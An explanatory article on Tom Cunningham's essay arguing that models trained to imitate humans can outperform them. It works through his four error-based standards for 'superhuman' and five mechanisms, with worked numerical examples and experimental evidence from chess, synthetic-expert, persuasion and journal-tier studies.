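# Tom Cunningham's argument that an AI which imitates humans can beat humans

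## What does the essay claim, and when does a machine count as beating humans?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a large body of human writing. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argues that such a model can do better than people even though it learns from them. The blog essay is dated both 6 October 2023 and 15 April 2024, the second presumably for a revision. He asks, for example, whether a model could write more persuasive prose than any person, or detect things in a photograph that no person can.

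Cunningham has a PhD from the London School of Economics and worked at Facebook and Twitter before turning to AI. According to his résumé, he was a resident fellow at the Integrity Institute in 2023, when he wrote the essay, then worked at OpenAI until 2025, and has since worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR published work of his in *Notes*, its series of research updates, as recently as August 2026.

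### Why imitation looks like a ceiling

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce what people say or do, with no separate measure of whether they were right. The most familiar case is next-word prediction, which *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares to autocomplete. The network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the words that might follow. Training adjusts the network to give the word that came next a higher probability in similar contexts.

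Nothing in this procedure checks facts. One of Cunningham's sample questions is the capital of Switzerland. If most people who wrote about it had put down Zurich, a network that favored Zurich would score better in training than one that favored Bern. The same goes for an image classifier that learns from the labels people attach to photographs. A perfect copy of one person would repeat that person's mistakes, and more training would only bring a network closer to such a copy. The idea of a human ceiling comes from this reasoning. By 2023, AI had caught up with people on many benchmarks (standard tests), largely by learning to predict what people would do. That record did not settle whether AI would stall at the human level or keep improving.

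Cunningham found surprisingly little discussion of the question. He singles out one exception, Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, who gave two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound. Models train on over 10,000 times as much text as any person sees, by Bowman's estimate, which gives them more to memorize and perhaps to synthesize. Developers also often add reinforcement learning, in which people judge a model's outputs and training strengthens the kind they prefer, so nobody has to demonstrate the desired behavior. As evidence, Bowman noted that models already appeared to be much better than people at guessing the next word of a text, and that people had taught models to do some simple tasks more accurately than the teachers could.

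Cunningham maps these two reasons onto two of his five mechanisms, specialization and tacit knowledge. The first match is loose, since Bowman's remark about synthesizing information sounds closer to what Cunningham calls interpolation. The five are noise reduction (individual errors cancel in a consistent answer), specialization (the model answers each question as the people who usually write about it would), interpolation (it combines what different people know), priors (it generalizes from different starting assumptions) and tacit knowledge (it absorbs judgments that people can make but cannot explain). He derives all five in a formal model and presents them as possibilities. He called the evidence on whether they happen in practice unclear, and blamed much of that on how researchers score models.

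### Four standards for "superhuman"

Whether a machine beats humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Cunningham's working definition is that the AI can answer some question better than any human can, but he also sets out four precise standards. All four use squared error, which is the squared difference between an answer and the correct answer, averaged over either every possible question or only those in one field.

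Here *a* is the correct answer to a question, *c* is the computer's answer, *h*ᵢ is the answer of person *i* out of *n* people, and E is the average over questions. The computer's error is E[(a − c)²], and each standard compares it with a different human benchmark.

| Standard | The computer's error must be no larger than | Formula for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
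| Medium | the error of the average answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Strong | the error of the best person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is closest on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

The last formula differs slightly from the one Cunningham printed. He takes the minimum of the signed differences and then squares it, which would sometimes select the person furthest from the truth, because their difference is the most negative. He labels the result the error of the "best human by question", so he clearly meant the person closest to the truth.

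A small example shows how much the benchmarks can differ. Ann and Ben answer two questions. Ann gets the first exactly right and is 10 too high on the second, while Ben is 10 too high on the first and exactly right on the second. Each has an average squared error of (0 + 100)/2 = 50, so the weak benchmark is 50. The average of their answers is 5 too high both times, which makes the medium benchmark 25. Ann and Ben tie for best person, so the strong benchmark is also 50. The super-strong benchmark is 0, because one of them is exactly right on each question. A model that is off by 3 on both questions has an average squared error of 9, so it beats the first three benchmarks but not the fourth. Asking the model is better than always asking Ann or always asking Ben, but worse than knowing which of them to ask on each question.

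Cunningham notes that either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet. Here the average answer is harder to beat than the best person. But if Ann had been right on both questions and Ben 10 too high on both, the best person would be harder to beat, with an error of 0, while the average answer would still have an error of 25.

Cunningham considers the super-strong case the interesting one. He thinks imitation can clearly meet the other three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that the fourth would require interpolation, better priors or the use of tacit knowledge. His formulas do allow an exception. If Ann were always 10 too high and Ben always 10 too low, their average would be exactly right, and a model that had learned to give the average would beat both of them on every question. But errors rarely cancel so neatly. If two people's errors are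 independent and normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, the average of their answers has an expected squared error of 0.5, while the closer answer has one of about 0.36. Adding more people widens the closest answer's advantage. Averaging alone will therefore usually fall short of the super-strong standard, so his claim holds as a rule of thumb.

The choice of human matters just as much in real tests. In 2023 Cunningham reported that the best score by a model on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, was 84%, a figure now long out of date. The benchmark's creators had given it to a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics, who scored about 40%, and to a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, who scored 90%. Cunningham also cites an experiment by Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023), who asked people recruited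 online to think up creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Human judges rated GPT-4, an OpenAI model, perhaps one standard deviation above the average participant, but its lead shrank when the comparison used only each participant's best idea.

### When human judgment is the answer key

All four standards need a correct answer. For some tasks, the correct answer is whatever people think it is, so the ceiling holds by definition. Cunningham's main example is language. A sentence has a particular meaning if the average person believes it does, so it is hard to see how a computer could understand it better than everybody. He allows for oddities such as the grammatical sentence made up of the word "buffalo" repeated. It has at least one valid reading that arguably nobody would find without a hint, but a computer that had learned only from ordinary human comprehension might find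 it. He does not think such cases matter much overall.

Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules, is similar. Cunningham, who worked on it for years, says the standard is typically either a majority vote among paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee. Suppose three raters judge every post, and each is in the minority on one post in ten. If a wrong label counts as an error of 1, each rater has an average error of 0.1. A model that departs from the majority on one post in twenty has an average error of 0.05, lower than any rater's. But at least two raters agree with the majority on every post, so the closest rater's error is always zero and a model can at most tie. Cunningham offers two explanations for why computers sometimes appear to outperform people on such tasks. The computer may be more consistent than people, or it may be outscoring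 amateurs on a test whose answers come from experts.

Whether a photograph shows a dog depends on what was in front of the camera, so people can label it wrongly. Yet most tests of image and speech recognition treat human labels as the ground truth, the standard for marking answers right or wrong. If a labeler has mistaken a fox for a dog, a model that correctly reports no dog loses a point. A model gets the top score by agreeing with the labelers every time, and any skill beyond theirs would look like error. To avoid this, Cunningham suggests that testers either photograph animals they already know to be dogs or blur existing photographs whose content is clear. By his argument, a classifier that had learned only from human labels could beat people on such a test, most plausibly by learning signs of dogs that people overlook. He wrote that nobody had yet run such a test.

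The human scores that models have to beat are also less reliable than they look. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined several tests of natural language understanding, including SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks in English. The best systems at the time outscored people on six of the ten, but the human scores were calculated differently from task to task. For a task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, its creators averaged the scores of individual annotators, which corresponds to Cunningham's weak standard. For a task that asks whether one statement follows from another, the human answer was the majority vote of five annotators, which is closer to his medium standard. Neither method compares the systems with the best person overall, or with the best person on each question.

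People also worked under worse conditions than the systems did. On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks they answered only a sample of the questions, in one case 3% of the test. Pay on one task averaged $3.60 an hour. The answer keys also contained mistakes. For a question about what factors cause changes in the motion of an object, one key listed "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as wrong. A system can match a faulty key by exploiting accidental patterns that appear in both the training data and the test, but a careful human reader doesn't have that help. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding in the models of the day, and that without fairer tests one could not claim the opposite either. Their criticism doesn't affect Cunningham's theoretical argument, but it removes what might have been the easiest evidence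 for it.

### What counts as imitation

Computers have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, but Cunningham does not use these victories as support. Such programs often train by self-play, playing against themselves and learning from who won. The result of a game does not depend on human opinion, so a superhuman Go program cannot show that imitation is enough. This puts him somewhat at odds with Bowman, who likens reinforcement learning from human judgments to the methods behind superhuman Go. The methods have much in common, but the reward in Go comes from the final position on the board rather than a person's preference. Cunningham's later *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) also separates models trained on human judgment from models trained against the real world.

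Chatbots are harder to classify, because their training has several stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The researchers used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests to reproduce such answers. The contractors then ranked the models' outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

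Cunningham counts the first stage as imitation because it only gives more weight to one group of people, the paid raters. He grants that it improves scores on most benchmarks, but suspects that a model that predicts what non-expert raters would write may be worse at drawing on the niche information that an expert has.

Cunningham says the ranking stage is not purely imitative, because the model is now trained to produce what people rate highly rather than what they would write themselves. In some domains these are the same. Where they differ, he thinks the main reason is tacit knowledge, because people can recognize a good summary or a persuasive paragraph without being able to produce one. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time. This comparison shows how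 much training on evaluations can add to training on text, but not whether either model beats people. "Imitation" in Cunningham's title therefore covers both copying what people produce and learning what they approve of, and his fifth mechanism depends heavily on the second.

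## How could a model trained to imitate people outperform them?

### Noise reduction

People give different answers to the same question, and one person's answer may change from day to day. A model that always gives the average answer removes this variation. The average squared error of a set of answers equals the squared error of their average plus their variance, which is how widely the answers spread around that average. Variance is never negative, so by this measure the average answer can't do worse than people do on average.

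Suppose the correct answer is 100 and three people say 90, 104 and 112. Their squared errors are 100, 16 and 144, which average about 86.7. The average answer, 102, is closer to the truth than any of the three, and its squared error is only 4. The difference, about 82.7, is the variance of the answers. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If all three had used the same faulty ruler, which added 10 to each answer, the variance would be the same, but the average would be 112, with a squared error of 144, and the person who said 90 would now say 100 and be exactly right.

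The same condition applies when answers are words, which can't be averaged. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, liken always choosing a model's most probable answer to taking a majority vote among the people it learned from. If most of those people share a misconception, they outvote the few who know better.

Averaging usually fails the super-strong standard, which requires beating whoever is closest on each question, because somebody is often near the truth. But it can meet the standard when nobody is ever close. Suppose two people are each always off by exactly 10, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other. Their errors cancel half the time and point the same way the other half, so the average has an expected squared error of 50, while the closer person's squared error is always 100.

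### Specialization

A model trained on text learns to predict what a passage's likely author would write, and that author is rarely an average person. Cunningham expects it to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. He quotes the blogger ryxcommar, who observed that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions, much as it answers in Spanish when asked in Spanish. Similarly, if pediatric radiologists label children's scans and veterinary radiologists label animals' scans, a model that learns from both could outperform any one of the radiologists across the whole collection.

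This works only if the people who write most about a topic also know most about it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which cites the essay, states this requirement for two experts *a* and *b* as E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0, where r is an expert's score on a question, g is the expert's share of the writing about it, and E is the average over the test questions. The expert who scores higher on a question should therefore generally also write more about it.

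A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, which averages to 70% across both. If each produces 80% of the writing in their own field, a model that repeats their answers in those proportions will be right 82% of the time. If they write equally about both fields, the model will be right 70% of the time, the same as each of them. If each produces only 20% of the writing in their own field, the model's accuracy drops to 58%. Even 82% is below the lawyer's 90% on law, and specialization alone can at best let the model match the right expert on each question.

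Cunningham uses astrology as his example of the condition failing. Most people who write about the character of Virgos believe in astrology, and when he asked GPT-4 about Virgos in October 2023, it listed their traits as fact. He expects similar problems with conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who talk most are sometimes the least accurate.

### Interpolation

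Unlike specialization, which relies on answers that somebody already knows, interpolation could produce an answer that nobody knows. Cunningham first explains it with a graph that shows the truth as a curve, such as the height of the land along a line of latitude. Each person has measured a few points and guesses the rest. If two people have measured points on opposite sides of a gap, a model that learns from both their records can estimate the height in the middle better than either person.

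Cunningham then expresses the idea as a linear model. A question **q** is a list of attributes, each equal to 1 or −1, and each attribute has a hidden weight in **w**. The answer is a = **q**·**w**, the sum of each attribute times its weight. People and machines both start by assuming that the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, then settle on the smallest weights (those with the lowest sum of squares) that fit all the answers they have seen.

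Cunningham leaves the weights in his example as symbols, but the example is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the answers are the profits of different fields, in thousands of dollars. The first attribute is the same for every field, the second is 1 if the farmer used fertilizer, and the third is 1 if the farmer watered the crop. The true weights are (5, 2, 1).

Person A has seen a field with both fertilizer and water, (1, 1, 1), earn 8, and a field with only water, (1, −1, 1), earn 4, so the second weight must be 2. The other two weights must add up to 6, but A has never seen either of those attributes change. The smallest weights that add up to 6 are 3 and 3, so A believes (3, 2, 3). Person B has seen the same first field earn 8 and a field with only fertilizer, (1, 1, −1), earn 6. By the same reasoning, B believes (3.5, 3.5, 1).

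Neither A nor B has seen a field with no fertilizer and no water, (1, −1, −1). A predicts a loss of 2 and B a loss of 1. The essay's formula doesn't work with duplicates, so we drop the repeated question. A model trained on both sets of records then has three different equations for three unknown weights. It recovers (5, 2, 1) and correctly predicts a profit of 2.

| Question | True answer | A | B | Model with both records | Average of A and B |
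|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

On the last question, the average of the two people's answers is −1.5, which is worse than B's answer alone. The model succeeds by combining the observations behind their opinions, so it must be trained on those observations. Cunningham concludes that if A is the only source and records everything, the model ends up with A's weights and repeats all of A's mistakes. If A records only part of what they saw, the model will generally do worse than A. Trained on the first field alone, it would divide the 8 equally among the three weights and predict about 2.7 for the field with only water, where A knew the answer was 4. It can still beat A by chance. For the field with only fertilizer, it would again predict about 2.7, which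 is closer to the true 6 than A's guess of 2. Cunningham therefore states this result as an average over possible worlds.

People can also write too much. Suppose A and B answer every possible question, including the ones they are guessing at. Cunningham conjectures that the model would then learn the average of their weights, and ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit conflicting data, gives exactly that. As the last column of the table shows, the model's answer on (1, −1, 1) is 2.5, although A knew the answer was 4. Its average squared error over the four questions is about 4.6, slightly worse than B's 4.5. He thinks LLMs succeed because people tend to stick to subjects they understand.

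Cunningham's real examples are weaker than his algebra. He admits he had not found a crisp question that an LLM can answer accurately and no human can. He suggests that recent models could write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which perhaps nobody could do without help. He also suggests that a model could translate between two languages when no single person speaks both. In one passage he says he knows of no explicit confirmation of this, but in another he presents it as something LLMs already do.

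Catalan is the example with data behind it. Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero (2021), in *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models*, tested GPT-3, whose training text included only about 35 million words of Catalan, or 0.018% of the total. Cunningham infers that the model can answer questions in Catalan whose answers no Catalan speaker knows. The experiment does not establish that, because each of its 1,060 questions came with a Catalan passage that contained the answer, so anyone who could read the passage could have found it. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 38 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, while smaller systems that had trained on Catalan questions scored 67. GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 38 as its size increased and the amount of Catalan stayed the same, which suggests that it carried skills over from other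 languages, a kind of interpolation.

### Different priors

The combined model predicted the fourth field's profit correctly because profits added up in the way it assumed. If a field with neither fertilizer nor water instead failed completely and lost 10, A and B would have exactly the same records, and the model would still predict a profit of 2, which is further from the truth than either person's guess. A learner's predictions about unfamiliar cases depend on its prior, meaning what it assumes before it sees any data.

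A machine's prior might suit the world better than a person's. In Cunningham's graph of this case, the truth is a wave. The human assumes that each unknown point resembles the nearest known one and misses the pattern, while a computer whose prior favors cycles finds it. He imagines a language model trained on a large set of astronomical records that contain a cycle no scientist has noticed. If someone asks whether there is a pattern, the model should answer, as a scientist would, that none is known, but its predictions of new observations might still follow the cycle.

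The model's answer therefore depends on how the prompt is worded. Cunningham compares a question, "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", with an unfinished record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In the training text, such a question is followed by a person's forecast, including any mistakes in the person's theory, while the rest of the record depends on where Venus actually was. A model that has learned the true cycle should use the human theory to answer the question and the cycle to complete the record. This stretches the idea of imitation, since the observers write down what they see in the sky and the model learns about the sky from their records.

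Cunningham knew of no clear case in which an LLM had beaten people because of better priors. In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and its answers implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. Good predictions would be enough to complete the unfinished record about Venus, but this network had not found a general law that it could apply to other questions.

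Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's built-in assumptions. The earlier network sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and initially treated neighboring bins as unrelated. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up across predictions. With these changes, a network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces, as in Newton's physics. But the researchers already knew Newton's laws when they chose these assumptions, so the same approach would be hard to apply to a pattern that no scientist has noticed, because nobody would know which assumptions to build in.

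Cunningham's evidence involving real experts comes from research, begun in the 1950s, showing that simple linear formulas predict better than clinicians. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) list ten areas where formulas had won, including psychiatric diagnosis, bankruptcy and parole violations. The exceptions were mainly medical, and in the two they describe, the doctors had examined the patients themselves and may have noticed things the formula left out. Hambrick (1998), summarizing the review that Cunningham cites, gives one likely reason for the experts' poor record: they often use rules in which the importance of one fact depends on another, while a linear formula just adds up the evidence. Cunningham thinks formulas won so early because these problems, unlike those involving images and text, had few variables compared with the number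 of cases.

Most of those formulas were fitted to actual outcomes, not to people's predictions. A closer precedent is judgmental bootstrapping, in which a researcher fits a linear formula to an expert's predictions and then uses it in place of the expert. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reviewed several such studies. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used the results of a personality test to predict whether patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of them, the formula that imitated their predictions did better than they did. In another study, 80 graduate students predicted the grades of other students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, and the formulas that imitated them averaged 0.50.

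Dawes then replaced the weights in the formulas with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each fact should count. In the study of grades, random weights gave an average correlation of 0.51, and equal weights gave 0.60, so the judges' own weights had added little. Part of the formulas' advantage over the judges must be noise reduction, since a formula always treats identical cases identically. But some of it may come from the linear form, which is itself a prior. Dawes and colleagues report that the consistent part of experts' judgments that did not fit a linear formula had no relation to accuracy. A large neural network could copy that part, which a linear formula cannot, and might therefore lose some of the advantage.

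The gains were sometimes small. The average correlation rose only from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their formulas, and Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, notes that many studies found the formulas' predictions similar to the experts' own. Even so, this is the most direct early evidence for Cunningham's thesis, because the formulas learned only from people's judgments and still predicted better than those people did.

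### Tacit knowledge

Cunningham's last mechanism relies on people being able to recognize good work that they can't produce. If a model learns to predict people's judgments accurately, its weights contain the tacit knowledge behind those judgments in a form that a computer can search.

In the linear model, **q** now describes something a person could make, such as a slogan, and the answer is how persuasive it is. The true weights are still (5, 2, 1), and we suppose that people's reactions follow them perfectly. One writer consciously believes that the weights are (5, −1, 1), perhaps having learned from a textbook to avoid the second attribute, and so produces (1, −1, 1), which is worth 4. The best slogan, (1, 1, 1), is worth 8, and the writer would recognize it as better on seeing it. A model that has learned from enough of the writer's reactions can find it by checking all eight combinations.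 The essay has a misprint here, since it describes explicit knowledge as imperfect but sets its weights equal to the true ones instead of not equal.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 attributes allow more than a million combinations. Cunningham therefore suggests searching with reinforcement learning or diffusion, a method that image generators use. He describes image generation as tacit knowledge in reverse, because a model first learns which images fit which captions and then constructs a new image to fit a given caption. He says such systems are about as good as the average person at recognizing images but far better than people at making them.

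This is also why he counts training on human ratings as a use of tacit knowledge. A rater only has to react to an answer, as the writer reacts to a slogan, and training then searches for answers that would get a good reaction. As evidence he cites an experiment in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models on people's evaluations of summaries. People preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But the raters had explicit criteria and, as far as he could tell, the people who wrote the summaries had no particular incentive to meet them, so some of the models' lead may reflect a clearer goal.

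The mechanism lets a model become better than people at making things, but it doesn't correct their standards. Suppose that people's reactions followed the weights (5, 2, −1), so that they disliked an attribute that helps. A perfect search would then choose (1, 1, −1), which people would rate at 8, but its true value would be 6, less than that of the slogan they had passed over.

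## Have models trained by imitation outperformed their sources in experiments?

In 2023 Cunningham judged the evidence unclear. He reviewed ten kinds of task and found that computers' clearest wins were in arithmetic and games, where they rely little on imitation. Computers also led on tests of image recognition and question answering, but most such tests treat human labels as correct. In face recognition, neural networks had only matched trained examiners, and in programming they were still behind experts. Among the writing tasks, he recorded a win over the average person only for summaries.

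### Summaries and persuasion

That win came mainly from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They first trained models to reproduce these summaries, which is pure imitation. They then paid people to choose the better of two summaries and used the choices for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT.

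A model trained only by imitation did not beat the posters, as raters preferred its summaries to the posters' own 43% of the time. A model a tenth of that size that had also learned from ratings won 61% of its comparisons, and a larger model trained the same way won about 70%, the figure Cunningham quotes. This fits his idea that people can recognize summaries better than the ones they write.

But his doubt about the comparison was justified. The raters judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read nothing else, but the posters had written their summaries before the experiment, for readers who had the whole post in front of them. In one example, a man asks for advice about a first date at the beach. His own summary leaves out that the date is the next day and that the couple will cycle there, while the model's includes both details. The models had also learned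 to write longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger model's share fell to about 65%.

For persuasive writing, Cunningham cited six papers from 2023 and found no clear sign that computers were superior. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides much stronger evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

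The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the first two experiments, which involved 275 human persuaders, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. This result corresponds to Cunningham's strong standard. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

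This is good evidence that AI can out-persuade experts in text, but weak evidence about imitation. The models were commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose training goes beyond imitation. Much of their advantage also came from speed, which is not one of Cunningham's five mechanisms. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Winning an argument also doesn't require knowing more about the truth, since the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did.

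### Chess players below a rating cap

Chess allows a cleaner test, because a model can learn only from records of human games and then be scored by its results in new games. Zhang and colleagues used chess to look for what they call transcendence, where a model scores higher than every source of its training data. This is close to Cunningham's strong standard, although they measure reward instead of squared error.

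They begin with a proof that perfect imitation is not enough. Suppose that *k* players are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that imitates them perfectly learns the average of these probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model then picks its moves at random according to f̄, this is the same as picking a player at random and letting that player move. Its expected reward R is therefore the average of the players' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

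R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The solution is to change how the model picks its output by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near zero makes the model almost always choose its most probable move.

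Suppose three players each find the one good move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise play a favorite blunder, which is different for each player. A model trained on their games learns to give the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move as often as the players do. At 0.5 the figure rises to 57%, and near zero it approaches 100%, because the good move is the model's most likely move even though each player blunders more often than not. If all three had the same favorite blunder, the model would give that blunder 60%, and at a temperature near zero it would almost always blunder.

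Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature achieves transcendence if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best source. This can happen even with one source. If a player knows the best move but sometimes moves at random, the model can filter out the random moves. Their proof that ordinary sampling cannot achieve transcendence assumes that every source is equally likely to answer each question, and they acknowledge that the result may change without that assumption. It does change in the earlier example of the lawyer and the cryptographer, where a model that repeated their answers in proportion beat them both.

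The researchers trained three networks of 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on chess games from the website Lichess. The first network's games were all between players rated 1000 or lower, and the limits for the other two were 1300 and 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers never gave them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the program Stockfish. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

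At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 450 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 93% against them, so the gain over the best players in the 1000 group was large. At a temperature of 1, neither network significantly exceeded its cap, as the proof predicts. The improvement seems to come from avoiding a few serious mistakes. Across 100 games by the network capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

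The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. The researchers attribute this to stronger players' mistakes being less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 who makes random errors, but the same is not true of a 1500 compared with a 2000. As evidence, they found that players' choices in common positions became less varied as the cap rose. That measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat, and it compares only three sets of games. Since the other two networks also ended up near 1500, the limit might partly reflect how well a small network can play without seeing the board.

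Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. In the example above, all three players already knew the good move and played it 40% of the time.

### Simulated experts and invented facts

Abreu and colleagues, whose team included three of the chess researchers, extended the work to specialization and interpolation. They kept the structure of a large database of facts but replaced its people, places and things with fictional ones, so no model could have been trained on the facts before. They created simulated experts, gave each a mixture of true and false beliefs, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts "wrote" about those beliefs.

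To test noise reduction, researchers gave every expert the same chance of being right about any fact and drew the errors independently. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80% correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, GPT-2 was about as accurate as a single expert.

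This easily meets the strong standard, but not the super-strong one. The chance that all 100 experts are wrong about a given fact is 0.8 to the power of 100, which is practically zero. At least one expert therefore knows the answer to almost every question, and a person who could tell which expert to ask each time would score close to 100%.

To test specialization, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how strictly experts kept to what they knew. An expert who is right about a share *s* of a subject writes down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). If α is 1, experts never write about subjects in which they know nothing. If α is 0.8, they include such facts 20% of the time. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it became nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. This supports Cunningham's claim that imitation works well because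 people tend to write about what they know. But the simulated experts' false beliefs were again random substitutions, so some of the accuracy may have come from voting. Real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, as in Cunningham's astrology example, so simulating shared misconceptions would be a harder test.

The test of interpolation used questions that needed facts from two different experts. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a certain novel, and another knows where that writer was born. Neither can say where the novel's author was born. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step examples, each combining two facts from the same expert's subject. They then asked it questions that combined facts from different experts' subjects.

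The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as always giving the most common answer of the right type. It had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so its errors usually came from failing to combine them. Describing the individual facts in more varied wording raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the writer's name, raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns interpolation back into specialization, because some expert knows the answer to each separate step. Still, no expert could have given the final answer, so this experiment comes closer than the others to the super-strong standard. It is also a small, artificial version of the crisp example that Cunningham said he could not find.

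### Tacit knowledge and priors

The chess and invented-fact experiments do not test Cunningham's other two mechanisms. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", and their experts had no knowledge that they could use but not state. Later studies come closer to testing these mechanisms, but none isolates either one as neatly.

The closest experiment on tacit knowledge is in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026). The researchers turned published articles into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Human experts and models then guessed which of four journal tiers had published each article, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right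 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. The best model trained on past articles and their tiers was right 59.2% of the time.

The model had learned a pattern in editors' past decisions that the editors on the panel could not apply as reliably. Written criteria worked less well than examples, and eleven leading general-purpose models given criteria designed by experts averaged only 31.1%. Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasoned in words before answering. It reached 40.3%, well below the model that directly imitated past decisions, as one would expect if much of the knowledge behind those decisions is hard to put into words.

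The comparison was uneven, however, because the models were trained on 4,479 management pitches labeled with the answers, while each editor judged eight without any practice. One editor got all eight right, so the model did not clearly beat the best person. Its lead may also come from noise reduction, since a pattern drawn from thousands of decisions cancels much of the inconsistency of individual editors. And a journal's tier records what a field rewards. As Gong and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure merit, and a model trained on it may share the field's bias against novel work.

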